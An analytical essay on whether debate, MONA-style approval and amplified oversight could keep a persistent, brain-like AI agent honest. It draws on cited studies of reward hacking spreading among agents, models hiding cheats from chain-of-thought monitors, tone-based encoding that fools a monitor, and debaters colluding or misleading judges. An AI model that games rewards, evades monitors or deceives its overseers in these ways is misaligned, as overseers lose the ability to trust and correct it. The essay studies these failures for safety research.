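The debaters in all these experiments first learned from human writing. Arnesen and colleagues began by training theirs on transcripts of people debating, then penalised it for moving too far from that starting point. Bob's early willingness to concede in the mathematics experiment also came from before the contest, since the rewards gave him no reason to concede. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect debate training to work only if the players don't start out so misaligned that they collude. That is a reasonable hope for a language model, because it has learned to imitate people. A brain-like agent would have to get any reluctance to collude from its reward function.

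An opponent's value may depend less on this history. Any learner rewarded by a fallible judge can gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and any opponent that loses when this works has a reason to expose it. But Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why debate kept their judge accurate, so nobody yet knows how much of the effect depended on a model that already wrote and reasoned like a person.

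The debate experiments also relied partly on the model's weights staying fixed during a debate. Developers can ask a language model each question independently by deleting the earlier messages from its context, but this would not undo what a persistent agent had learned from them. The proof for prover–estimator debate similarly requires Alice's strategy to be fixed, because Bob derives his own by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. Developers could freeze a fork of the agent and let Bob prepare against it, but the guarantee would apply to the fork and not to the original, which would keep learning.

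Developers also separated debate from use, so they can discard Bob's critiques and release a model that only gives first answers. But if a persistent agent plays both parts itself, instead of leaving them to temporary forks, it carries what it learned as Bob into its next job. That could include learning that invented quotations win arguments.

The agent in the safety case is the closest to a persistent agent, because it keeps learning while it works. But its developers decide what it learns from, correct it every k steps and clear its workplace after each run. The agent that runs a company learns from every customer between corrections, and resetting the agent each night would erase the experience that makes it useful.

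## Debate verdicts as the agent's reward

Debate verdicts would shape a brain-like agent more than they shape a language model, because the agent learns its desires from its reward function. If developers reward it for winning debates, its desires will depend on what wins debates.

### From a verdict to a plan

Suppose the agent that runs a company also debates its plans before a judge. The judge names a winner, and the reward function gives the agent +1 for a win, whether honest or dishonest, and −1 for a loss. The temporal-difference update then raises or lowers the value function's estimates for the situations that led to the verdict. Before the next debate, the agent imagines several ways of arguing and pursues the one it values most.

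If the agent wins 70 per cent of its debates when it argues honestly, its average reward for honest debates is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it wins 95 per cent when it misleads the judge, its average reward for those debates is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Once it has tried both approaches often enough, its estimates will settle near these values, and it will mislead the judge whenever it can, even if it started without any wish to deceive.

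The agent might never get that far if it rarely tries anything it expects to do badly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0 for misleading the judge, it would need five such wins in a row before that estimate passed 0.4. But it can also learn to mislead in small steps. An otherwise honest argument might leave out one awkward figure and win slightly more often, so the agent leaves out two the next time. Byrnes describes a similar gradual progression from flattery to manipulation, and from not mentioning a borderline problem to covering one's tracks. An agent with a good world model might not need practice. Once it values the judge's agreement, it can predict that a misleading argument will win that agreement, and use the argument the first time it thinks of it.

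If the agent's opponents adopt the same deceptive tactics, two equally skilled deceivers will each win half the time and average a reward of 0. Neither has a reason to go back to honesty if an honest debater would usually lose to a deceptive one. Two equally skilled honest debaters would also average 0, so a developer could not tell from the rewards alone whether the debaters were honest.

### What gets the credit for a win

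The agent gets one verdict after many statements and has to work out which of them helped. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, suppose all estimates start at 0, a win earns a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first win raises the estimate for the last turn to 0.1. In the next debate, with a discount of 0.9, the estimate for the turn before it rises by only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Other methods use the verdict to update every turn at once, but they also reward turns that didn't help. If an agent argues soundly for nine turns, mocks its opponent in the tenth and wins, it may learn that mockery helps it win.

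Developers can pause an agent while its work is graded, so that it experiences no delay before its reward. In 2025, Byrnes considered a set-up in which an agent sends an email and its developers stop it until a person has graded the message, then restart it with the reward already in place. Even if grading took a week, the reward would seem to the agent to follow immediately. The same method would work after the last statement of a debate.

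The pause also hides the judge's reaction, which matters because an agent tends to value noticeable things that come just before a reward. Byrnes imagines a machine that gives you a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You would come to want the cookies, not the clouds, and would take the cookies straight from the machine if you could. But if someone secretly stimulated your brain's reward system each time you looked at a wispy cloud, you would come to like looking at clouds. A verdict on a screen is like the cookie, whereas an agent rewarded without seeing the verdict might come to like making the kind of argument that wins.

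Pausing does not help when it takes months to find out whether a verdict was right. If the judge approves a bad pricing plan in March and customers leave in September, the agent has spent six months making other plans with a value function that the March verdict changed. A penalty in September would mostly change how the agent values whatever it was doing that month.

With enough debates, the agent can also separate things that usually go together. Suppose it predicts its reward from two features of an argument:

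V = b + t × (argument is true) + c × (judge finds it convincing)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. True arguments are usually convincing, so t and c will both grow at first. But the judge sometimes rejects a true argument or accepts a false one, and the only weights that predict every verdict correctly are b = −1, t = 0 and c = 2, which give truth no value of its own. In a related effect that psychologists call blocking, an animal learns little about a new signal if another signal already predicts the reward.

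In practice, the agent has to guess what the judge will find convincing, and it gives some weight to truth as long as doing so improves the guess. It could therefore give truth less weight as it gets to know the judge. A persistent agent that faced the same judge for years would be especially prone to this.

### Winning by any means

Byrnes briefly discussed debate in a 2021 survey of ideas, which he called a brain dump and warned readers not to rely on. He expected verdicts to make an agent want to win by any means, which might include attacking its opponent, the judge or the computer system that contained them.

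The usual reply is that the opponent has a reason to expose such a plan, because it loses if the plan works. In the example above, the opponent would need to expose only 26 per cent of the misleading arguments that would otherwise have won to reduce the success rate of misleading the judge from 95 to about 70 per cent, the same as for honesty. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate, gives this reply some support.

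Byrnes did not think equal ability would be a reliable safeguard. An agent that keeps learning also keeps having new ideas, so one player may carry out a plan the other has never considered. He added that in computer security the attacker has always had the advantage.

An average exposure rate can hide this problem, because an opponent might expose nearly all the familiar tricks and none of the new ones. Suppose a new trick wins ten debates before opponents learn to answer it. With a learning rate of 0.1, those wins raise its estimated value from 0 to 0.65, well above the 0.4 for honesty. Later defeats will lower the estimate, but the agent may also have learned that new tricks work for a while, which gives it a reason to look for another. The harm from wrong verdicts depends on what is being decided, and even one could do serious harm if it gave the agent control of something important.

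Byrnes also worried that the two players might cooperate. Only one can win a debate, but if they want the signal for winning rather than the win itself, both can get it by interfering with the system that sends it, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. The debate reward itself would then give them a shared interest, whereas the two forks that stayed silent about each other's flawed plans had one from their other work.

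His later writing weakens this objection. He now expects agents to want things that have tended to come just before reward, more than the reward signal itself. An agent that can see someone press a reward button will probably want the button pressed, and may try to take control of it. It won't necessarily want to short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understands how the wire works, because it judges that plan by its present values. A person can likewise understand an addictive drug and decline to try it. If the agent did short-circuit the wire once, its value function would change and it would want to do so again.

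On this account, whether two debaters can gain from cooperating depends on what each one wants. They can't both succeed if each wants the judge to name it the better debater, but they can if each just wants a green light to come on at its own terminal. A commenter thought this distinction too fragile to rely on, since a slightly smarter agent might pursue the reward itself rather than the button. Byrnes replied that an agent can understand the wire without wanting to use it, but he does not claim to know of any reward function that would be safe for a superintelligent agent. Debaters with opposed interests would still each have a reason to manipulate the judge.

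### Honesty and not getting caught

In 2025, Byrnes extended his criticism to all behaviourist rewards, which include nearly every reward in the technical literature. A penalty for lying can only follow lies that someone notices, so in practice it punishes getting caught.

Suppose the agent tells 100 lies during training. Its opponents expose 80 of them, for a reward of −1 each, and the other 20 win, for +1 each. If the value function treats all lies alike, the best it can do is value each at −0.6, which is wrong every time. If it distinguishes the lies that opponents will expose from the ones they won't, it can predict every reward. Training reduces the value function's errors, so it pushes the function towards this distinction.

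Byrnes argues that the agent cannot be relied on to settle on "never lie" just because that rule is simpler. A preference for simple rules decides the matter only when there is no evidence against them. Game-playing programs already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, and an exception for undetectable lies would be no harder to learn.

Developers could also set traps, giving the agent what looks like a safe opportunity to cheat and penalizing it if it does. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several failed escape attempts. If the guards die in a riot and the front door is open, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free.

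Debate improves the odds of catching a lie. If opponents exposed 99 lies in every 100, lying would bring an average reward of −0.98, and an agent that couldn't tell in advance which lie would go undetected would do best to be honest. One commenter made a similar argument against Byrnes, writing that AI helpers need only be good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes assumed that the misbehaving system had perfect abilities and its overseers had all the flaws.

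Byrnes accepted that good helpers might keep a comparably powerful agent from going very far wrong in training. But his claim was about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it. He compared the agent to a small child who loves climbing trees and says he would like to climb the highest mountain in the world. Adults can't easily stop him from wanting to climb the mountain, even though they can easily keep him off it.

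A persistent agent would spend most of its time without an opponent. When the company-running agent writes to a supplier, nobody gets a reward for finding false statements in the letter. If debates have taught the agent to value claims that survive a challenge, it will also notice that the supplier cannot challenge what it writes.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, finds the same incentive in the way companies now train language-model agents, which receive a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Harsher penalties help up to a point. Suppose a monitor catches a share q of the agent's misleading arguments and replaces the verdict with a reward of −5. The average reward for misleading the judge is then

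0.9(1 − q) − 5q

The average reward for misleading falls below 0.4, the reward for honesty, once q is more than about 8.5 per cent. But if the agent finds a way to mislead that the monitor catches only 3 per cent of the time, the average goes back up to 0.72. False alarms also reduce the average reward for honesty, which drops from 0.4 to about 0.24 if the monitor wrongly penalizes 3 per cent of honest arguments.

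Baum argues that an agent in this position may treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. More training could then make it less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem, because an agent that recognizes such training can learn to follow the rules only there. This is an analysis of incentives, so it shows which behaviour earns more reward, not how often training will produce it.

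### When other agents see a wrong verdict

Verdicts can also influence agents that took no part in the debate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied something close to this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

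When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the agents in the experiments ran OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

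The label "accepted" worked much like a verdict. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated anyway. The rejected cheats still contained code that passed the test. A judge who corrects a wrong verdict has the same problem, because the correction doesn't remove the winning argument from anyone's memory.

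Honest agents could do more by speaking up early. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one already accepted in the record. This favours debate over later review, because debate puts criticism before the decision.

The effect also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Replacing the agent therefore removed most of the effect, but the developers of a persistent agent could do that only by giving up its experience.

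These models had fixed weights, so what they had seen could affect them only while it was in their context. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also didn't always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

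### Approving a plan before it goes ahead

Developers could use verdicts differently, to approve each step of a plan before the agent takes it, and never reward the agent for how the plan turns out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s with the highest total of

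r(s, a) + expected reward from everything that follows

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. In the temporal-difference update, this amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding rᴬ to the reward. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer as the agent takes them.

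Suppose the company-running agent must choose between an accurate reporting system and one that conceals late deliveries. The overseer rates the accurate system at 0.6 and the other at 0.2, because she can't see what the second one is for. Over the next six months, the accurate system would earn a reward of 0.5 a month, and the concealing one 0.9 a month because the company would look better run. With no discounting, ordinary training gives the accurate system a total of 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6 and the concealing one 0.2 + 5.4 = 5.6, so it favours concealment. MONA uses only the overseer's ratings of 0.6 and 0.2, so it favours the accurate system, even if she never discovers what is wrong with the other one.

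Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion,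 and the monitor almost never penalized this. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application made no difference to the decision.

The remaining test used a simple grid world, where a program had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks into the hole for double the reward. The MONA version pushed in one block, as intended.

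The approval must not depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested a variation on the loan task in which a frozen model made a decision from each summary and the outcome served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen one through the summary's tone. Developers who use debate could correct the judge's mistakes by waiting to see how approved plans turn out, as with the pricing plan that failed in September. But putting those results into the reward would restore the agent's incentive to arrange good-looking results.

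MONA leaves the agent free to deceive the overseer within a single step, for example by describing a bad plan attractively. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, and debate is a natural candidate. Two forks could argue about a proposed step, and the judge's confidence in the step would serve as rᴬ. But a debate also has several steps, and a player might make a harmless-looking concession in the second turn to set up a trap in the eighth. To prevent this, the developers would have to reward each statement as the player made it, and the judge would have to rate statements without knowing how the debate would continue.

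The drawback of MONA is that the agent never learns good strategies that its overseers don't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked like a mistake to top players. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because the harm it would prevent is still limited.

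Byrnes rejects it mainly because he expects an agent trained this way to be too weak. He also doubts that short-term rewards always produce short-term desires. A commenter had argued that every reward covers a limited stretch of past behaviour, so an agent should be interested only in schemes that succeed within a similar time. Byrnes answered that his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan. Developers would also have to stop giving a persistent agent other rewards based on outcomes. If they kept rewarding the company-running agent for profit, it would still have a reason to choose the concealing system.

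### Using a verdict only as information

A debate can also inform a human without rewarding the agent. Two temporary forks of the agent argue about a plan, the human reads the transcript and decides what to do, and the developers delete the forks. The original agent receives no verdict, so its value function does not learn to favour whatever persuades the human.

Never training the agent on debate verdicts also protects the debate as a test, because the agent has less opportunity to learn what gets past the judge. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training against a monitor can make bad behaviour harder to detect, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. In their example, an agent that earns money by sending out malicious code learns to compress the code so that a scanner misses it.

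The forks would still care about the result, because they start with the original's desires. If the human signs a contract because of the debate, and the developers reward the agent for the profit, then persuading the human has led to a reward even though the verdict itself was not rewarded. The original would not remember how its forks had argued, but it would learn that contracts of this kind bring in money, and future forks would argue for them more eagerly. The human should therefore treat such a debate as advice from interested parties. Debates are safer when the answer does not affect the agent's rewards, but a company most needs advice on questions where it does.

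Developers can also turn a test into a training signal without meaning to. Suppose debates fail to expose 10 per cent of badly motivated agents, and the developers build another version whenever a debate exposes one. If they build up to 20 versions and all are badly motivated, there is an 88 per cent chance that one will pass. The developers would then have selected an agent that debate did not expose, even though they never rewarded any version for winning a debate.

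The original agent also learns nothing from a good criticism, so its skill in debate will improve only as a side effect of its other work.

### Rewarding what the agent thinks

Byrnes thinks human morality depends on rewards that are not behaviourist. In his view, a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover because the brain's reward system responds partly to what the person is thinking. Developers might try something similar with an agent, giving it +1 for winning a debate only if a detector found that it had meant to inform the judge, so a misleading argument would earn nothing even if it fooled everyone.

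The detector would have to recognize deception in a world model full of unlabelled entries. In 2021, Byrnes imagined showing the agent the word "deception", then a video of Alice deceiving Bob, and looking for entries that became active both times. He had no strong argument that this would work, or that it wouldn't. Researchers can already do something similar with small language models. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-8B to recognize when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for a model working alone to 1 for a model with explicit permission, the detector's average score was 0.49 when the model saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label.

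Byrnes also warned that a detector that had learned from videos of other people might not distinguish the thought "I am deceiving Bob" from the thought "Alice is deceiving Bob". The agent should dislike only the first. Confusing them would be a serious problem in a debate, because a critic who lost reward for every thought about deception would learn to stop thinking about it, and would then be useless for exposing an opponent's lies.

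Some of Byrnes's readers objected that his argument against behaviourist rewards also applies here. If the detector is imperfect, the agent may learn to avoid thoughts that set it off, and follow the rules unless it can fool the detector. Byrnes partly agreed. He had already noted that not every reward based on thoughts makes an agent safer. He thinks a curiosity reward, which depends on what the agent finds new, makes alignment harder.

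The closest evidence comes from language models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using one model to read another's reasoning and look for cheating on programming tasks. This worked much better than watching only actions and answers, even when the monitor was the weaker model. When the researchers made the monitor's judgment part of the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under heavier training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

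Google found something similar when it analysed an existing training run in which training also acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. If the number of cheats also grew by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled.

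This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a comparable run where the training signal was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. Cheng adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

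A model's written reasoning is an output, like its answer, so a penalty on it is closer to a behaviourist reward than to the kind Byrnes has in mind. A detector that read the agent's internal activity might be harder to fool, but a brain-like agent could learn to hide its plans from the detector, as it could from an opponent that reads its activations.

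## Checking an agent six months into a project

Developers who can't reliably read an agent's thoughts can still check its decisions. A busy agent makes too many decisions for people to review, so in many oversight plans, a weaker AI system that people trust checks a sample of them. Researchers call this amplified oversight. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that it will fail for an agent that has been learning for months, because an overseer can't judge one decision without knowing much of what the agent knows.

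### What ten checks would cost

In Byrnes's example, an agent has spent six months working out a strategy and an organisation for a new company, and its overseer is slightly less capable. Supporters of amplified oversight expect such an overseer to be able to do whatever the agent does, but less efficiently, perhaps by using a large team of copies that think for longer. This extra work would be practical if the overseer had to check only 0.1 per cent of the agent's decisions. Byrnes replies that all the decisions build on what the agent has learned about this particular business, so to judge even one, the overseer would have to redo most of the project up to that point.

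To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in 1,000 hours of work, and the overseer checks ten of them, at hours 50, 150 and so on up to 950. For each check, the overseer needs to know 80 per cent of what the agent had learned by that hour, and learns it as fast as the agent did. The check itself then takes an hour.

| How the overseer works | Hours for ten checks |
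|---|---|
| Judges each decision without any background | 10 |
| Follows the project and learns the background once | 770 |
| Sends a new copy to learn the background for each check | 4,010 |

Redoing the whole project would take 1,000 hours, so checking 0.1 per cent of it in 770 hours saves less than a quarter of the work. If the overseer learned at half the agent's speed, the check would take 1,530 hours. Checking fewer decisions would hardly help, because the overseer spends nearly all the time learning the background. Once it had the background, it could check another 90 decisions from the same period in 90 more hours.

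A small sample also tends to miss rare faults. If 5 per cent of the decisions are careless, ten random checks have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. If ten of the 10,000 decisions belong to a plan to take over the company's bank accounts, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Byrnes had made the argument at greater length in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The proposal might be excellent, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about metallurgy and this aeroplane to tell whether it is. If the auditor's approval is the agent's only reward, the auditor must also be able to pick this proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones that would not advance the design.

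That standard is higher than many checks need. An overseer who only wants to prevent harm can see that the email is safe without knowing whether it is useful. Byrnes's argument is strongest when the overseer's opinion is the reward, as in MONA, and weaker when the overseer is looking for fraud or sabotage. But harm can also depend on background. A discount for one customer looks innocent unless the overseer knows the customer has promised the agent something in return.

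### Decisions that an overseer can judge separately

Many of a company's decisions can be checked with little background. A financial auditor can match an invoice to a delivery note and a bank payment without learning how to run the business. If 9,000 of the 10,000 decisions are like this, about nine of the ten checks will take little work. The remaining 1,000 probably include the choice of market and the first senior appointments, so developers would have to select those decisions deliberately instead of sampling at random.

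An overseer can also test some results directly. For example, it can run a new billing program on a thousand old orders and compare the totals, without knowing what the agent was thinking when it wrote the program. Direct tests work less well when a strategy's effects take years to appear or when the agent can influence the measurement.

Software is an intermediate case, because much of the background is in files that a reviewer can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on all code changes its staff propose internally. The reviewer does significantly better when it can see the whole repository than when it sees only the change. This supports Byrnes's premise that background matters, but it also shows that a newcomer can pick up the background quickly if it is written down. After six months of dealing with customers,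 though, the agent would know a good deal that is not in any file.

The MONA researchers have a partial answer to the cost argument. In an online discussion of the method, one of them, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the overseer sees the agent's past actions as well as its latest step. He also suggested that an agent operating a computer should take perhaps a hundred actions between checks instead of one. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to ask for explanations, run a forecasting exercise, or spend thousands of hours researching a single action.

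Spending so much time on one decision makes sense if the decision is important and the agent rarely makes similar ones. A company might reasonably spend 500 hours checking a plan to enter a new country, but not checking a reply to a customer. The overseer benefits from seeing the history only as far as they can absorb it, and a list of the agent's actions leaves out much of what the agent learned from them.

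### Finding an overseer and keeping it trustworthy

Byrnes also doubts that developers would have a suitable overseer. In 2025 he considered language models trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make much difference. They have become much more capable since then, which weakens this objection. A weaker brain-like AGI would be better at the job, but he doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy, because of the problem with behaviourist rewards that he describes in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025).

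One commenter replied that the chain can start with a person, who isn't scheming, and build up from there as iterated amplification does. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written, but said he rejected the plan for other reasons, including the resources checking would require.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects more of today's methods to keep working. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote that training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and AI control (using an AI system safely even if it may be working against its developers) should all transfer to MuZero-like systems. He also expects weaker versions of any new kind of AI to come before a full AGI, which would give developers something to practise on. Neither point removes the burden of background knowledge, but practice with a weaker agent could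 show how large that burden is.

Even a trustworthy overseer might not stay trustworthy, and Byrnes calls the supervisory task "inherently corrupting". The overseer has to learn the agent's new ideas to judge what the agent is doing. If those ideas change the agent's motives, they could change the overseer's too.

This claim is in some tension with his account of imitation, in which a brain-like agent that watches someone join a queue learns facts but acquires no new desires. By the same reasoning, an overseer could learn how the agent hides losses without wanting to hide any. Most fraud investigators stay honest after years of studying fraud. But the new facts could change what the overseer does. Its value function has never been trained on a choice between disclosing a loss and moving it to a foreign subsidiary, so nobody can be sure how it will rate the second option once the overseer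 understands it.

The overseer's reward also matters. In the discussion of MONA, a reader proposed letting a weak, trusted model make the decisions with advice from a stronger one. Someone replied that if developers train the weak model on how well the task goes, it will learn to accept all the advice and will no longer limit what the stronger model can do.

Research on language models provides some evidence that an agent's record can influence whoever reads it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated investment fund. Each model had instructions to maximize profit, but received messages from others in the simulation urging it to buy stocks in low-emission companies instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models kept almost perfectly to the profit goal, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from it.

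The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's fund, along with its full record, and had them run it for another ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, moved the fund further from its goal. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the instructions.

In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 steps reducing emissions, as instructed, and was then supposed to go back to pursuing profit. Newer models replaced it ten steps later. Most of them understood the goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the low-emission stocks the fund already held. An overseer might likewise recognise a bad new decision but accept the bad arrangements that earlier decisions had created.

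An earlier study by Arike and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, suggests why this happens. They replaced an agent's past actions in its record with random text. The more of this text the record contained, the further the agent strayed from its goal. The agent seemed to be copying the pattern in its record rather than forgetting an instruction given much earlier.

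These experiments changed only what the models had in context, whereas a persistent overseer would store the influence in its weights. Menon and colleagues also asked the models to continue the work rather than judge it, and a model may be less influenced by mistakes when they are identified as someone else's. The effect differed in a second simulation, set in an emergency room, so it may depend heavily on the task.

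### A fork as overseer or opponent

Developers could avoid having to teach an overseer by using a fork of the agent instead. A fork made just before a decision has all the agent's knowledge, including its tacit knowledge, so each check in the earlier example takes an hour and ten checks take ten hours. This is the strongest reply to Byrnes's argument about the time oversight takes, and it requires only that developers can copy the agent.

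A fork also starts with the agent's motives and blind spots. Suppose the agent makes 100 bad decisions: 60 through carelessness, 30 because of something it has never understood, and 10 because it wants something its developers don't. A fork with more time to think might catch 50 of the careless ones. It would probably miss most of the 30, and it would have no reason to report the last 10.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how this can happen in a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run small shops in Anthropic's offices for months. The AI shopkeeper gave too many discounts, so the companies added an AI manager, running on the same underlying model, to approve its financial decisions.

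Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency toward customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both reduced the shop's revenue. Anthropic concluded that the two agents had many of the same weaknesses, and that the business may have become profitable despite its manager.

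Both were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance. A staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled it. To catch the problem, the staff member needed to know one fact about the law and almost nothing about the shop. So an outsider with little background can be worth using alongside a fork that has all of it.

A reviewer can be useful even when it shares a model with the author. OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same Codex model as the system that writes the code, and more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. That figure measures how helpful developers found the comments, but it provides little information about the flaws that both reviewer and author missed.

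Debate could reward a fork for exposing a bad decision, which would give it a motive that the original lacks. One of the researchers who worked on MONA suggested using copies of the agent as debaters and judge, with a person still involved, unless there was reason to fear collusion. The person could not read a record of trillions of words, but a debater could point out that a step that looks impressive only repeats something from much earlier.

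For the company-running agent, this could reduce 760 hours of background to a few disputed facts. One fork defends a cheap contract with a supplier, and the other answers that the supplier missed three deliveries in the spring. The person looks up the deliveries and decides. If the second fork instead says that the supplier's manager sounded evasive on the phone, the person may have nothing to look up. They would then have to trust one of the forks, and both would still have the original's interest in how the contract turns out.

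Giving a fork a new role may not be enough to change how it behaves. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in their instructions to reducing emissions, leaving each model with a record of its own earlier actions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted well. A fork told to switch from running the company to criticising it after six months would face a similar change.

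### Old forks and new ones

If the agent works 40 hours a week, a fork stored for a month lacks about 160 hours of the agent's experience. Developers can avoid this by making a new fork for every check, but deleting it afterwards loses whatever it learned about the agent's mistakes and didn't put in its report. A permanent overseer would remember those mistakes and get better at finding them, but it would also become a second persistent agent that somebody would have to check. Developers can't merge what the overseer learns into a newer fork.

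Nobody knows how fast forks of a brain-like agent would drift apart. Developers could measure it by giving the agent and a stored fork the same hundred test decisions every month. If agreement fell from 97 decisions to 80 over three months, developers could tell from the drop that the agent had changed, but not whether it had learned something true or started to want something new.

An old fork has the same ambiguity. It is safer in that it predates any bad motive the agent has acquired since, but this doesn't help if the motive was already there. It will also object to good decisions that it doesn't know enough to understand. If 2 per cent of the agent's decisions reflect a new and unwanted motive, and a three-month-old fork objects to 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest, only about 5 per cent of its objections will be to decisions that reflect the motive.

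Old forks may be more useful for finding out when the agent changed. If developers store a fork every month and become worried about a decision in the sixth, they can ask each fork what it would have done. Suppose the forks from the first four months would all have told a customer about a late delivery, and the later ones would not. The developers can then concentrate on the fifth month, about 170 hours of work instead of 1,000. They could also tell the fourth fork what the agent learned next, one fact at a time, and see which fact changes its answer. This works best for questions that the early forks can understand and for fairly sudden changes.

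### Records, explanations and pauses

Keeping written records is a less time-consuming way to preserve the background. Suppose the agent spends 100 of 1,000 hours writing notes, and the overseer can read them five times as fast as the agent wrote them. The overseer then gets the recorded background in 20 hours. But the notes contain only what the agent could put into words and chose to include.

For a language-model agent, such notes can be most of its memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this memory as a loop in which the agent writes records, manages them and reads them back. An overseer can read the same records. The survey lists trustworthy reflection and learned forgetting among the open problems, so an agent may store a wrong conclusion or discard something the overseer needs. A brain-like agent would act mainly on what it had learned in its weights,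 so its notes could be accurate but leave out the real reason for a decision.

Fixed procedures can make an agent easier to check, because an overseer can confirm that the agent followed them without knowing everything it knows. In the shop experiment, one of the most effective changes was to make the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its prices went up and the waits it promised became longer, but both were more realistic.

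Developers could also require an explanation at every important step. The MONA researcher who proposed debate would have people prefer several steps they can follow to one correct leap they can't. This slows the agent down and sometimes rules out the leap entirely. If the explanations affect the reward, Byrnes expects them to gradually become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false where the auditor can't check.

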